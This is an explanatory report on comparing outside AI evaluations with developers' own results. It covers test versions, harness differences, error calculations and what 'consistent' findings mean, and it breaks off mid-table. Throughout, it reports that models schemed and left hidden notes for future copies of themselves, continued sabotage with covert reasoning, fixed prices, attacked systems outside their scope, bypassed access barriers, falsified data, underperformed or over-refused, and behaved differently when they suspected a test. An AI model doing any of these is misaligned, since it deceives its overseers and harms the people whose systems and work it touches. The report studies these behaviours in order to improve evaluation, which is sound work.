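Apollo's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4 shows how much results can depend on the version tested. Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo's scenarios typically give a model a goal, then a chance to pursue it covertly against its developer's wishes, which Apollo calls scheming.

Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied. The snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo didn't think the snapshot could cause catastrophic harm when it schemed, but still advised against deploying it publicly or within Anthropic.

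In the system card, Anthropic wrote that these findings largely matched its own observations. It attributed them mostly to the snapshot's compliance with harmful system prompts. While investigating this, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. It restored the dataset and changed its training in several other ways, because it didn't think the omission was the only cause. It also noted that in most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, and that some details looked artificial, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co."

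Anthropic then released Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version, as the card acknowledges. Anthropic believed that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios, and based this mainly on similar scenarios in its own automated tests. At release, the outside evidence was a warning about a version that the public would never use, and readers had only Anthropic's word that the warning no longer applied.

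Apollo Research later tested the released model, and its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares that model with the early snapshot on seven tasks in two settings. When the prompt gave a goal without urging the model to pursue it (or, in one task, gave no goal at all), the released model schemed roughly half as often overall as the snapshot, a statistically significant drop. When the prompt said that only the goal mattered, scheming decreased on four tasks and increased on three, with no significant change overall. The released Opus 4 still schemed more than any of the Sonnet models, Anthropic's smaller line, that Apollo compared it with.

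This partly supports Anthropic. The released model did much better in the setting closer to ordinary use, so applying Apollo's original warning to it would have been too pessimistic. But "roughly in line" with other deployed models seems generous, at least compared with the Sonnet models. Anthropic's explanation also doesn't quite fit the retest. If the early snapshot schemed mainly because it obeyed prompts too readily, one might expect the largest improvement with the most forceful prompts, but Apollo found it with the least forceful ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the restored dataset dealt with harmful instructions, while the goals in Apollo's prompts could be as harmless as promoting renewable energy.

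The released model might also have schemed less because it was better at recognising tests. Apollo checked for this only superficially and found that models wrote about being tested, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of cases. That is far too few to explain why scheming halved, though the models may have recognised some tests without writing it down.

Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It hadn't known how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or which safeguards Anthropic would add before release. It also found that people sometimes misunderstood the advice after the card came out. It now thinks it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment, which is close to what Anthropic did. This wording would also have made more sense to readers of the card, who would only use the finished model.

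The LessWrong post *notes on claude 4 system card* argues that when a snapshot has one glaring defect, testers keep running into it and have little time to look for anything else. They may also blame it for behaviour that had another cause. The post concludes that a second outside assessment would have been almost as valuable as the first. The retest doesn't fully solve this problem, because repeating the same scenarios on the final model shows only whether the known defect has shrunk. Testers need new scenarios to find the problems it obscured.

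### Testing the wrong variant

Testing a variant of the model can raise the same problem. Anthropic reports in a September 2026 system card that outside and internal experts tested how much Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone develop biological and chemical weapons. They mostly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, but even that snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks.

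The experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. The biology experts' median score for how much it helped was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower. Such weaknesses were central to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel weapons.

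Anthropic suspects, however, that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only variant than in the released model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. This matters because the experts' ratings would understate the danger if the variant they tested was less capable at science than the released model. A mismatch can also exaggerate a problem. In Apollo's tests, for example, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 acted deceptively seven times as often as the ordinary one.

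Anthropic considers the experts' results still relevant because it readily saw similar weaknesses in the ordinary Mythos 5.1. It also ran its automated tests of skills relevant to novel weapons on the final version. The model exceeded Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability on one of these tests, which involved predicting whether altered virus shells would package properly. But these tests cover narrow skills, and the evidence about planning and scientific judgement, which mattered most to the conclusion, came largely from the variant the experts tested.

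The card is also inconsistent about which version Anthropic tested. The summary of its catastrophic-risk findings says all the evaluations in that part of the card used the final snapshot, but two pages later Anthropic explains that the expert tests and several automated scores came from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The detailed account is presumably correct, and in general a reader should trust the description beside a test over a blanket statement elsewhere.

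### Ways to close the gap, and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is to repeat the whole evaluation on the release candidate. For automated tests this mainly takes computing and some staff time, and AISI's reruns on four released Claude models show that it is practical. Expert trials are harder to repeat, because the experts have to be available again and will remember the tasks. A full retest can also delay the launch, and if the retest finds a fault, the developer may fix it and so create another version to test.

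Testing after release, as Apollo did with Opus 4, avoids the delay and gives the public information about the model people are using. It comes too late to affect the release decision, although the developer could still add safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer can at least agree in advance to publish such results alongside the original ones.

The tester can also run *bridging tests*, a small selection of the original tests, on both the early snapshot and the release candidate, which takes less work than a full retest. If the results match, there is some reason to think the other early findings still apply, but if they differ, a fuller retest is needed. The tester should choose the set and define what counts as a meaningful change before seeing the later results.

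The Mythos Preview figures show why a bridging set needs many short tests more than it needs a few long ones. With 200 short tasks for each snapshot, a tester would have about an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the success rate from 50% to 64%. Using the same tasks for both snapshots raises this chance, because differences in difficulty cancel out. The most informative tasks are those that the early snapshot sometimes solved, since a task it always solved can't reveal an improvement. To test behaviour, the set needs different kinds of prompt. If Apollo had repeated only the scenarios with strongly worded goals, it would have concluded that Anthropic's changes had made little difference.

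Bridging tests can't detect a new capability or fault that none of the chosen tasks involve. They also require access to the release candidate, even if only for a day or two. A developer could offer to run the tests itself, but the tester would then have to hand over its secret tasks and trust the developer's results.

A developer can help the tester decide which tests to repeat by listing what it changed after supplying the snapshot, such as new datasets, further reinforcement learning and changes to the filters. If it only restored a dataset about harmful system prompts, a result on sabotage needs retesting more urgently than one on finding software flaws. Writing the list takes the developer little time, but the list may reveal confidential methods, and the tester usually can't verify it. No one can reliably predict a model's behaviour from a description of its training, either. Anthropic's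 account of what it changed in Opus 4 was fairly detailed, but readers couldn't tell from it that scheming would stay about as common under strongly worded prompts.

The tester and developer can also agree to limit changes after testing. The strictest agreement would require the developer to release exactly the snapshot that the tester examined. The results would then apply directly to the released model, but the developer couldn't fix what the tester found. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to release the early Opus 4 or abandon it. A more workable agreement would allow fixes but require the developer to report them and let the tester repeat the affected tests. It could also require a full retest after any substantial new training, or if the release candidate scores well above the tested snapshot on the developer's own capability tests.

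## Comparing outside results with the developer's own figures

An outside tester and a developer can report different scores on what looks like the same test if they used different model snapshots, problems, tools or scoring rules. Chance can also produce a difference. Equal scores need the same scrutiny, because differences can cancel out. For example, a tester may match the developer's figure by accident if a weak harness lowers the score and an easier set of tasks raises it.

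### Matching the tests, then checking for chance

Before asking who is right, a reader should compare the two tests on six points:

1. **Model version.** Both scores should come from the same snapshot and variant, with the same safeguards on or off.
2. **Task set.** Benchmarks go through editions, and two tests with the same name may share only some of their problems.
3. **Harness.** The most important differences are usually in the tools and in what the model can remember between steps.
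4. **Budget.** This includes tokens, time, reasoning effort and attempts. The best of eight attempts will beat the average of eight.
5. **Scoring.** The two sides may treat refusals, cheating or half-finished work differently.
6. **Number of tasks and runs.** Without these, nobody can work out how much of the gap might be chance.

Often the reader can't match every test condition, but it still helps to work out whether each difference would raise or lower the score. For example, if the outside tester had a smaller token budget and still got a higher score, the budget can't explain the gap.

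The next step is to check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the developer's model solved a proportion *p*₁ of *n*₁ tasks, and the outsider's solved *p*₂ of *n*₂. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far it would vary by chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval. If that interval excludes zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

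The formula assumes that the results are independent. Fifty tasks run six times each don't give 300 independent results, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. The formula is also unreliable when there are very few successes or failures. Fisher's exact test works better in those cases, as with the ten runs of each Claude Mythos Preview snapshot. If a behaviour never occurred in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

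### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that Epoch AI, which created and runs the benchmark, published its own result on 18 April 2025. In Epoch's test, the version of o3 that OpenAI had released by then solved only about 10%.

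Epoch used 290 problems from a February 2025 edition and thought OpenAI might have used the 180 in an edition from the previous November. If that is right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.252 \times 0.748}{180} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{290}} \approx 0.037$$

The gap of 15.2 percentage points is about four standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from 8 to 22 points, so chance is a very poor explanation. With only 30 problems on each side, the same percentages would have given a standard error of 9.6 points, and the interval would have included zero.

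Several differences could explain why Epoch's result for o3 didn't match OpenAI's. In a statement quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness, more computing during the test, or different problems. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI attributed the gap to the model, saying the released o3 was better optimised for real-world use and speed than the version demonstrated in December, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

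OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's, as BusinessGhana notes. If that score came from a setup close to Epoch's, the test harness and computing power could account for most of the gap, and the change of model would matter less than Zhou implied. Running the released model with OpenAI's December setup would test this. Epoch could also report its score on the older problems separately.

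Epoch's figure would have been more useful to a company deciding whether to use o3, because it measured the product on sale. OpenAI's figure was more relevant to how well the technology could perform with ample computing power, but readers needed to know that this was what it measured.

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath complicates the comparison. The company funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, according to Epoch AI's data notes, reproduced by Our World in Data. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that the institute needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that many contributors did not know about the arrangement. Training on those problems, even by accident, could have raised OpenAI's score, though Epoch did not suggest that this had happened. Comparing scores on the problems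 OpenAI had with scores on those it didn't would be a useful check.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

One outside organisation can also get very different scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use the memory features its own developer built. With these features, Astra keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long histories. Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness measures how well it plays under the same conditions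 as other companies' models, while its 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness measures how well it plays with OpenAI's context management.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
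| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, one maximum and the other "high". That difference hardly matters, because the score with the adapter is still 98.6% at maximum effort. The harness accounts for nearly all of the gap, and the adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. The formula for proportions doesn't apply to these scores, because ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people, not simply the share of games it finishes.

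OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh while gradually losing its record of earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

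ARC Prize's results for Astra support this objection, even though a developer has an obvious motive to dispute a low outside score. The objection was specific enough for someone else to test. OpenAI and ARC Prize still disagree about what to measure. OpenAI recommends settings that match its own products. ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should manage with the minimal interface, and that using the same interface for every company's models keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes labelled scores for both setups.

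The labels matter because many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, only the second of which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage did this. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol isn't directly comparable with Astra's 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games and Astra's score comes from a semi-private set.

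### Mistakes on both sides

When an outside score disagrees with the developer's, the developer's may be the wrong one, even though the developer knows the model better. Anthropic's test of AI research skill is an example. It measures by what factor a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Training time depends on the processor, and Anthropic discovered that it had never controlled which processor each run used. In June 2026 it repeated the test on a single configuration, with about 30 trials per model.

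| Model | Published speed-up | Speed-up on fixed hardware | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× | +43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | +46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | +59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | +2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× | −0.5% |

The errors were uneven, so they distorted comparisons between models as well as individual scores. Opus 4.6 had appeared clearly better than Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on fixed hardware. Mythos 5 scored 69.61 on the fixed hardware, about 14% above Mythos Preview's new score. It would have looked 64% better compared with Mythos Preview's old published score, which might have alarmed someone watching for a sudden acceleration in AI research.

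The system card for Sonnet 4.6 contained a second mistake. It gave the score as 16.53, although Anthropic's own analysis had produced 22.33. Opus 4.5's published score was also 16.53, so perhaps someone copied the wrong number.

None of this changed a decision about a capability threshold. All five models were far past the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic had treated as significant, and the company had stopped relying on these tasks for that decision. But an outsider who tested Opus 4.7 on good hardware that spring could have reported a 50-fold speed-up, and readers would probably have blamed the outsider for the difference from Anthropic's figure.

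Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI also corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because the company had misconfigured the evaluation, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Outside testers make similar errors. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The flaw, which AISI itself disclosed, weakens the claim that the models could beat those defences from outside. It affects the comparison between models less, assuming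 that all three had the same advantage.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That matters for what the public can do with the model, but it doesn't contradict the result, because the test measured capability with the safeguards off. TRT Haber also reports that the model took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the shorter time presumably comes from one of the fastest runs.

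### Mythos 5 and sabotage that had already begun

Comparisons of a model's tendencies are harder because developers and outside testers seldom run the same test. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, AISI tested a version of it by starting it from a transcript of sabotage already under way, as it later did with Opus 5. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When it continued from a transcript that included reasoning, its reasoning and its visible output disagreed in 69% of cases, which AISI regards as covert behaviour. It never compromised the research when AISI started it without a sabotage transcript.

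AISI acknowledged that a model might never encounter such a transcript in real use. It still called the increase noteworthy, because a model can drift into misconduct through a misunderstanding or a small first step, and is more dangerous if it tends to continue.

Anthropic published these findings in its system card but did not consider the behaviour actively dangerous. It pointed out that the actions in the transcripts were not the model's own, which is fair, and AISI had made much the same point. Anthropic also said it had seen similar results in such tests of earlier models, but this is hard to reconcile with AISI's figures, in which the earlier models continued only 1% or 2% of the time.

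Anthropic's own tests had also found Mythos 5 more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to this kind of prefilled start, but only somewhat. In another test, Anthropic resumed real coding sessions from just before a Claude model had done something destructive. Mythos 5 behaved destructively about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to do wider damage. Yet Anthropic's summary describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. A reader of that summary would not have expected the large difference AISI found in a setting that matters for safety.

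A second outside tester also found a decline. Andon Labs had the same underlying model run a simulated vending-machine business against competitors and told it that only the most profitable agents would survive. It was the only model to initiate price-fixing, sometimes after describing the practice as unethical and illegal. But when AISI and the nonprofit Meridian Labs ran Petri, a standard automated test of behaviour, Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly every measure. The outside findings therefore depended heavily on the situations testers chose.

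Less than two months after the release, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's cyber-testing incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Unequal testing doesn't explain the gap, since AISI had used Mythos 5 in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. In June, AISI had said it did not know whether a willingness to continue sabotage would carry over to other settings. The incident doesn't settle that question, but it makes Anthropic's reply look too relaxed.

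### Astra's out-of-scope attacks

OpenAI's tests and AISI's gave conflicting results on whether Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model works on extremely hard hacking problems. Near the target is a "honeypot", an easier system that holds the answer but that the model is not authorized to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol seriously attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol, perhaps because that figure covers other effort settings.

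AISI simulated difficult hacking tests in which Astra appeared to have internet access by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, as OpenAI reports in the card. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

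AISI published its own account on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The article does not relate the 29.2% to the 12% in the card. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance if AISI used similar numbers of runs. The figures probably come from different sets of runs or different scoring, so averaging them could mislead.

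Part of the reversal may reflect ability, since completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is better at hacking. Ability can't explain all of it, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than Sol. The choice of scenario probably matters more. OpenAI modelled its test on the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents attacked systems around an evaluation. AISI modelled its test on cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Both tests checked for a known failure, and Astra repeated only one of them. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target the honeypot test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions generally.

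The main weakness of AISI's result is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them, so real systems get limited protection from a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated.

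OpenAI printed AISI's finding without disputing it. Six days after publishing the card, it revised the alignment section to stress that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. However, the overview still describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and doesn't mention AISI's result, the most important outside finding in the card.

Some of OpenAI's own results had also been less favourable to Astra than the honeypot score. In a test of whether models respect warnings such as "access denied", Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials.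 These results support a general improvement over Sol, with exceptions that OpenAI already knew about, but AISI found a more serious exception.

Apollo Research's findings were closer to OpenAI's. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. This difference is also far too large to be due to chance. But Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment, because Apollo had only three days for testing and the model often wrote that it was being evaluated. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not correct for any change in a model's behavior when it suspects a test.

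### When developers test each other's models

Developers can also act as outside testers for one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with simulated harmful requests much more readily than o3 or its own Claude models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but made more mistakes.

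These results added a comparison that a developer can't provide by testing only its own models. Readers can better judge whether a high refusal rate reflects useful caution when they see how many questions another model answers correctly or gets wrong. An exchange also brings in tests that the model's developer didn't write and is less likely to have trained the model to pass.

The companies are competitors, though, and a test built around one company's models may not suit another's. Anthropic says its main automated behaviour audit is designed specifically for Claude, and it uses the simpler, public Petri tests to compare Claude with other developers' models.

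## Weighing a statement that outside findings are consistent with the developer's

Sometimes neither side has a score that settles the question, and the only comparison is one sentence in a summary. In three system cards from 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model could not automate AI research and said that outside findings were consistent with this. In June, it wrote that METR's testing of Claude Mythos 5 "was consistent with this conclusion". It used nearly the same words for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In the Opus 5.5 card three weeks later, it attributed the consistent findings to "external testing" in general.

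A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic thinks no model has crossed the threshold, mainly because its staff use the models every day and the models don't seem close to replacing them. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called this a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer and admitted that its basis is hard to show to others. An outside assessment would therefore be very useful, provided that it is independent of Anthropic's own judgement.

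### Four things "consistent" can mean

Two findings are consistent if both could be true, and many findings meet that standard without making each other more likely. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't finish a three-week research project without help. An outside finding that is consistent with this could have any of four relations to it:

- *The tester confirmed the claim.* It set out to check that exact statement, examined or repeated the developer's evidence, and found that the statement held.
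- *The tester reached the claim independently.* It gave the model research projects of its own, watched it fail, and came to the same conclusion without relying on the developer's data.
- *The tester found nothing against the claim.* It ran some tests, and no result contradicted the developer. If the longest test was a one-day task, no result could have.
- *The tester answered a different question.* For example, it measured how often the model exaggerates its work. The result is compatible with the claim because it has little to do with it.

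One report can do several of these at once, because a developer's conclusion usually has several parts. It helps to ask which test results would have led the developer to call the findings inconsistent. If almost none would have, the word "consistent" adds little information.

### Mythos Preview: two named testers and no named findings

Anthropic states that METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release in April 2026, and that it incorporated their findings into its risk assessment. It doesn't claim that the findings agreed with its conclusion. It also doesn't report what either organization found, so readers can't tell how the findings relate to that conclusion.

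The card describes one outside test of research ability in detail, but doesn't name the organisation that ran it. An early snapshot of the model rediscovered four of the five key insights needed to solve an unpublished machine-learning problem, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers thought the task might be unusually easy to automate because it was well defined and gave fast, clear feedback.

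This test measured how much of one research problem the model could solve in a limited time, which is a different question from the one Anthropic was asking. The time was so short that the card describes the results as a lower bound, so they can't show that the model is below a threshold.

An outside opinion would have helped more on whether AI had sped up the improvement of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores, rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. Anthropic argued that AI had not caused this. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify and reported that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence and the evidence it was least able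 to support in public.

It then wrote that external reviewers had received additional detail, and pointed readers to the part of the card on external testing. That part mentions neither the detail nor the reviewers' response to it, so readers can't tell whether it convinced the reviewers.

### Mythos 5: a judgement without an upper bound

Anthropic printed an excerpt from METR's report on Mythos 5 nearly fifty pages after the summary. METR had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved for METR before. METR could not establish an upper bound without more hard tasks, a problem it now has with most frontier models.

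METR found that Mythos 5 sometimes misinterpreted nuanced instructions and, in a separate open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Based on these observations, the record of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also thought the model was roughly on trend. It added that a better and more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information from the developer.

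Anthropic's summary states that Mythos 5 remains "well below the capability level of our human engineers". METR's conclusion supports part of this, since a model that can't reliably complete projects lasting several weeks can't replace a whole research staff, whose work includes such projects. But a model just short of replacing them would also fit METR's description, so the conclusion doesn't show that Mythos 5 is *well* below their level.

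METR's conclusion also does not establish whether AI had doubled the pace of research. A model could greatly speed up a company's work through a few narrow skills without being able to replace anyone. Anthropic had acknowledged in April that this was possible for Mythos Preview, though unlikely.

The agreement between METR's findings and Anthropic's rests mainly on the weaknesses METR saw and on the trend. The 38 tasks contributed less than a reader might expect from their number. If Mythos 5 had solved all of them, METR would still have reported no upper bound, and Anthropic could still have called the results consistent with its own.

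A fairer summary would be that METR thought the model probably couldn't complete research projects of several weeks on its own, but couldn't find the limit of the model's abilities and asked for more time and information. This is hardly longer than Anthropic's sentence, and readers would have known how confident METR was.

### Mythos 5.1: ten days and 212 supplied scores

METR received more information for Mythos 5.1. According to the text Anthropic printed, the company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and related controls, and an interview with a member of its "AI R&D Intel" team. METR based its assessment mainly on this material and on what it knew about earlier models. It also used another source it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's capabilities.

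METR's own testing was a supplement. Over ten business days, with access to the model's visible reasoning, it ran three tests:

- *Budget NanoGPT Speedrun* is the constrained contest in training a small language model that METR later also used for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Opus 5 and Fable 5 (the version of Mythos 5 for general use, with stronger safeguards). METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models specifically for tasks like this.
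- *Sunlight* asks a model to carry out open-ended research and write a report on it. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level.
- *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* tests conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments. Mythos 5.1 was below expert level here too.

METR again concluded that the model was "likely unable" to automate projects lasting several weeks. It suspected that the skills the model showed in the Speedrun would not be enough to speed up research drastically, because feedback in real research is often sparser and more expensive than in a test. It still expected Mythos 5.1 to speed researchers up noticeably, and more than Mythos Preview had.

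Anthropic's summary states that the model's ability to accelerate research inside the company is "in line with current trends". METR had written that the Speedrun result was consistent with an "above-trend" increase in specific capabilities relevant to AI research. The two statements are compatible, because METR was writing about particular skills and Anthropic about overall progress. They may also refer to different trends. Anthropic's index puts Mythos 5.1 above the line its models followed before Mythos Preview, but roughly on the line they have followed since. Even so, a reader of the summary alone would not learn that one of METR's three tests had pointed towards faster progress.

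METR also stated in a footnote that it had not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic concludes in this part of the card that the model doesn't cross such a threshold. METR's findings are relevant to that conclusion, but METR did not check it.

### Opus 5.5: two questions about acceleration

For Opus 5.5, METR asked (A) whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and (B) whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. These questions are much closer to the second way of crossing the threshold than anything in METR's report on Mythos 5. It also makes sense to separate them. Anthropic pointed out in April that any AI speedup in the work leading to Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the trend couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.

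METR's five tasks mostly provide evidence on (A). Testing a finished model can't show how quickly people did the work that produced it, so evidence on (B) has to come largely from inside Anthropic.

METR again stated that it was not verifying compliance with any policy threshold, so its work does not count as confirmation in the strict sense. It also did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and drafted the text, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final version.

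The sentence in Anthropic's summary answers neither question and doesn't name the tester. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and another organisation, Frontier Design, among the evaluators, so a reader of the summary can't be sure whose findings were consistent. How to classify the statement depends on how METR answered (A) and (B) and what evidence it used. A "no" based mainly on METR's own evidence would be an independent conclusion about acceleration. If METR merely saw no sign of acceleration, it found no evidence against the claim.

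| Model | What Anthropic concluded | How the outside work relates to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | It does not cross the threshold | Unclear for METR and Epoch AI, whose findings Anthropic didn't report; the unnamed tester answered a different question |
| Mythos 5 | It can't replace researchers | METR reached this largely independently, but only as "likely" |
| Mythos 5 | It is *well* below human engineers | METR found nothing against it |
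| Mythos 5 | AI has not doubled the pace of progress | METR answered a different question |
| Mythos 5.1 | It can't replace researchers | METR reached this partly independently, relying mainly on Anthropic's information |
| Mythos 5.1 | Its effect on the pace of research is in line with trends | METR found nothing decisive against it, though one test showed an above-trend gain in some skills |
| Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | They do not cross the policy threshold | METR answered a different question, as its own notes make clear |
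| Opus 5.5 | AI has not doubled the pace of progress | METR studied dramatic acceleration, so either an independent conclusion or nothing against it |

None of these is a confirmation, and Anthropic didn't claim one. "Consistent" is literally accurate for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but many readers will probably take it to mean that METR checked the conclusion and agreed.

### How far agreement should change a reader's mind

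How strongly an outside tester's agreement supports a developer's claim depends on how likely the tester was to agree even if the claim were false. If the tester would nearly always have agreed, the agreement is very little evidence.

Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a model can't automate AI research. If the claim is true, the tester's report will agree with it 95% of the time. If the claim is false, a lenient test will still produce agreement 60% of the time, perhaps because its tasks are too short to reveal the ability. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence after a report of agreement should be

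$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.95}{0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.855}{0.915} \approx 0.93$$

The report has raised the reader's confidence by only about three percentage points. For a stricter test, whose results would match a false claim only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives a confidence of about 99%.

It may be easier to imagine 1,000 such claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false.

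| | Lenient test | Strict test |
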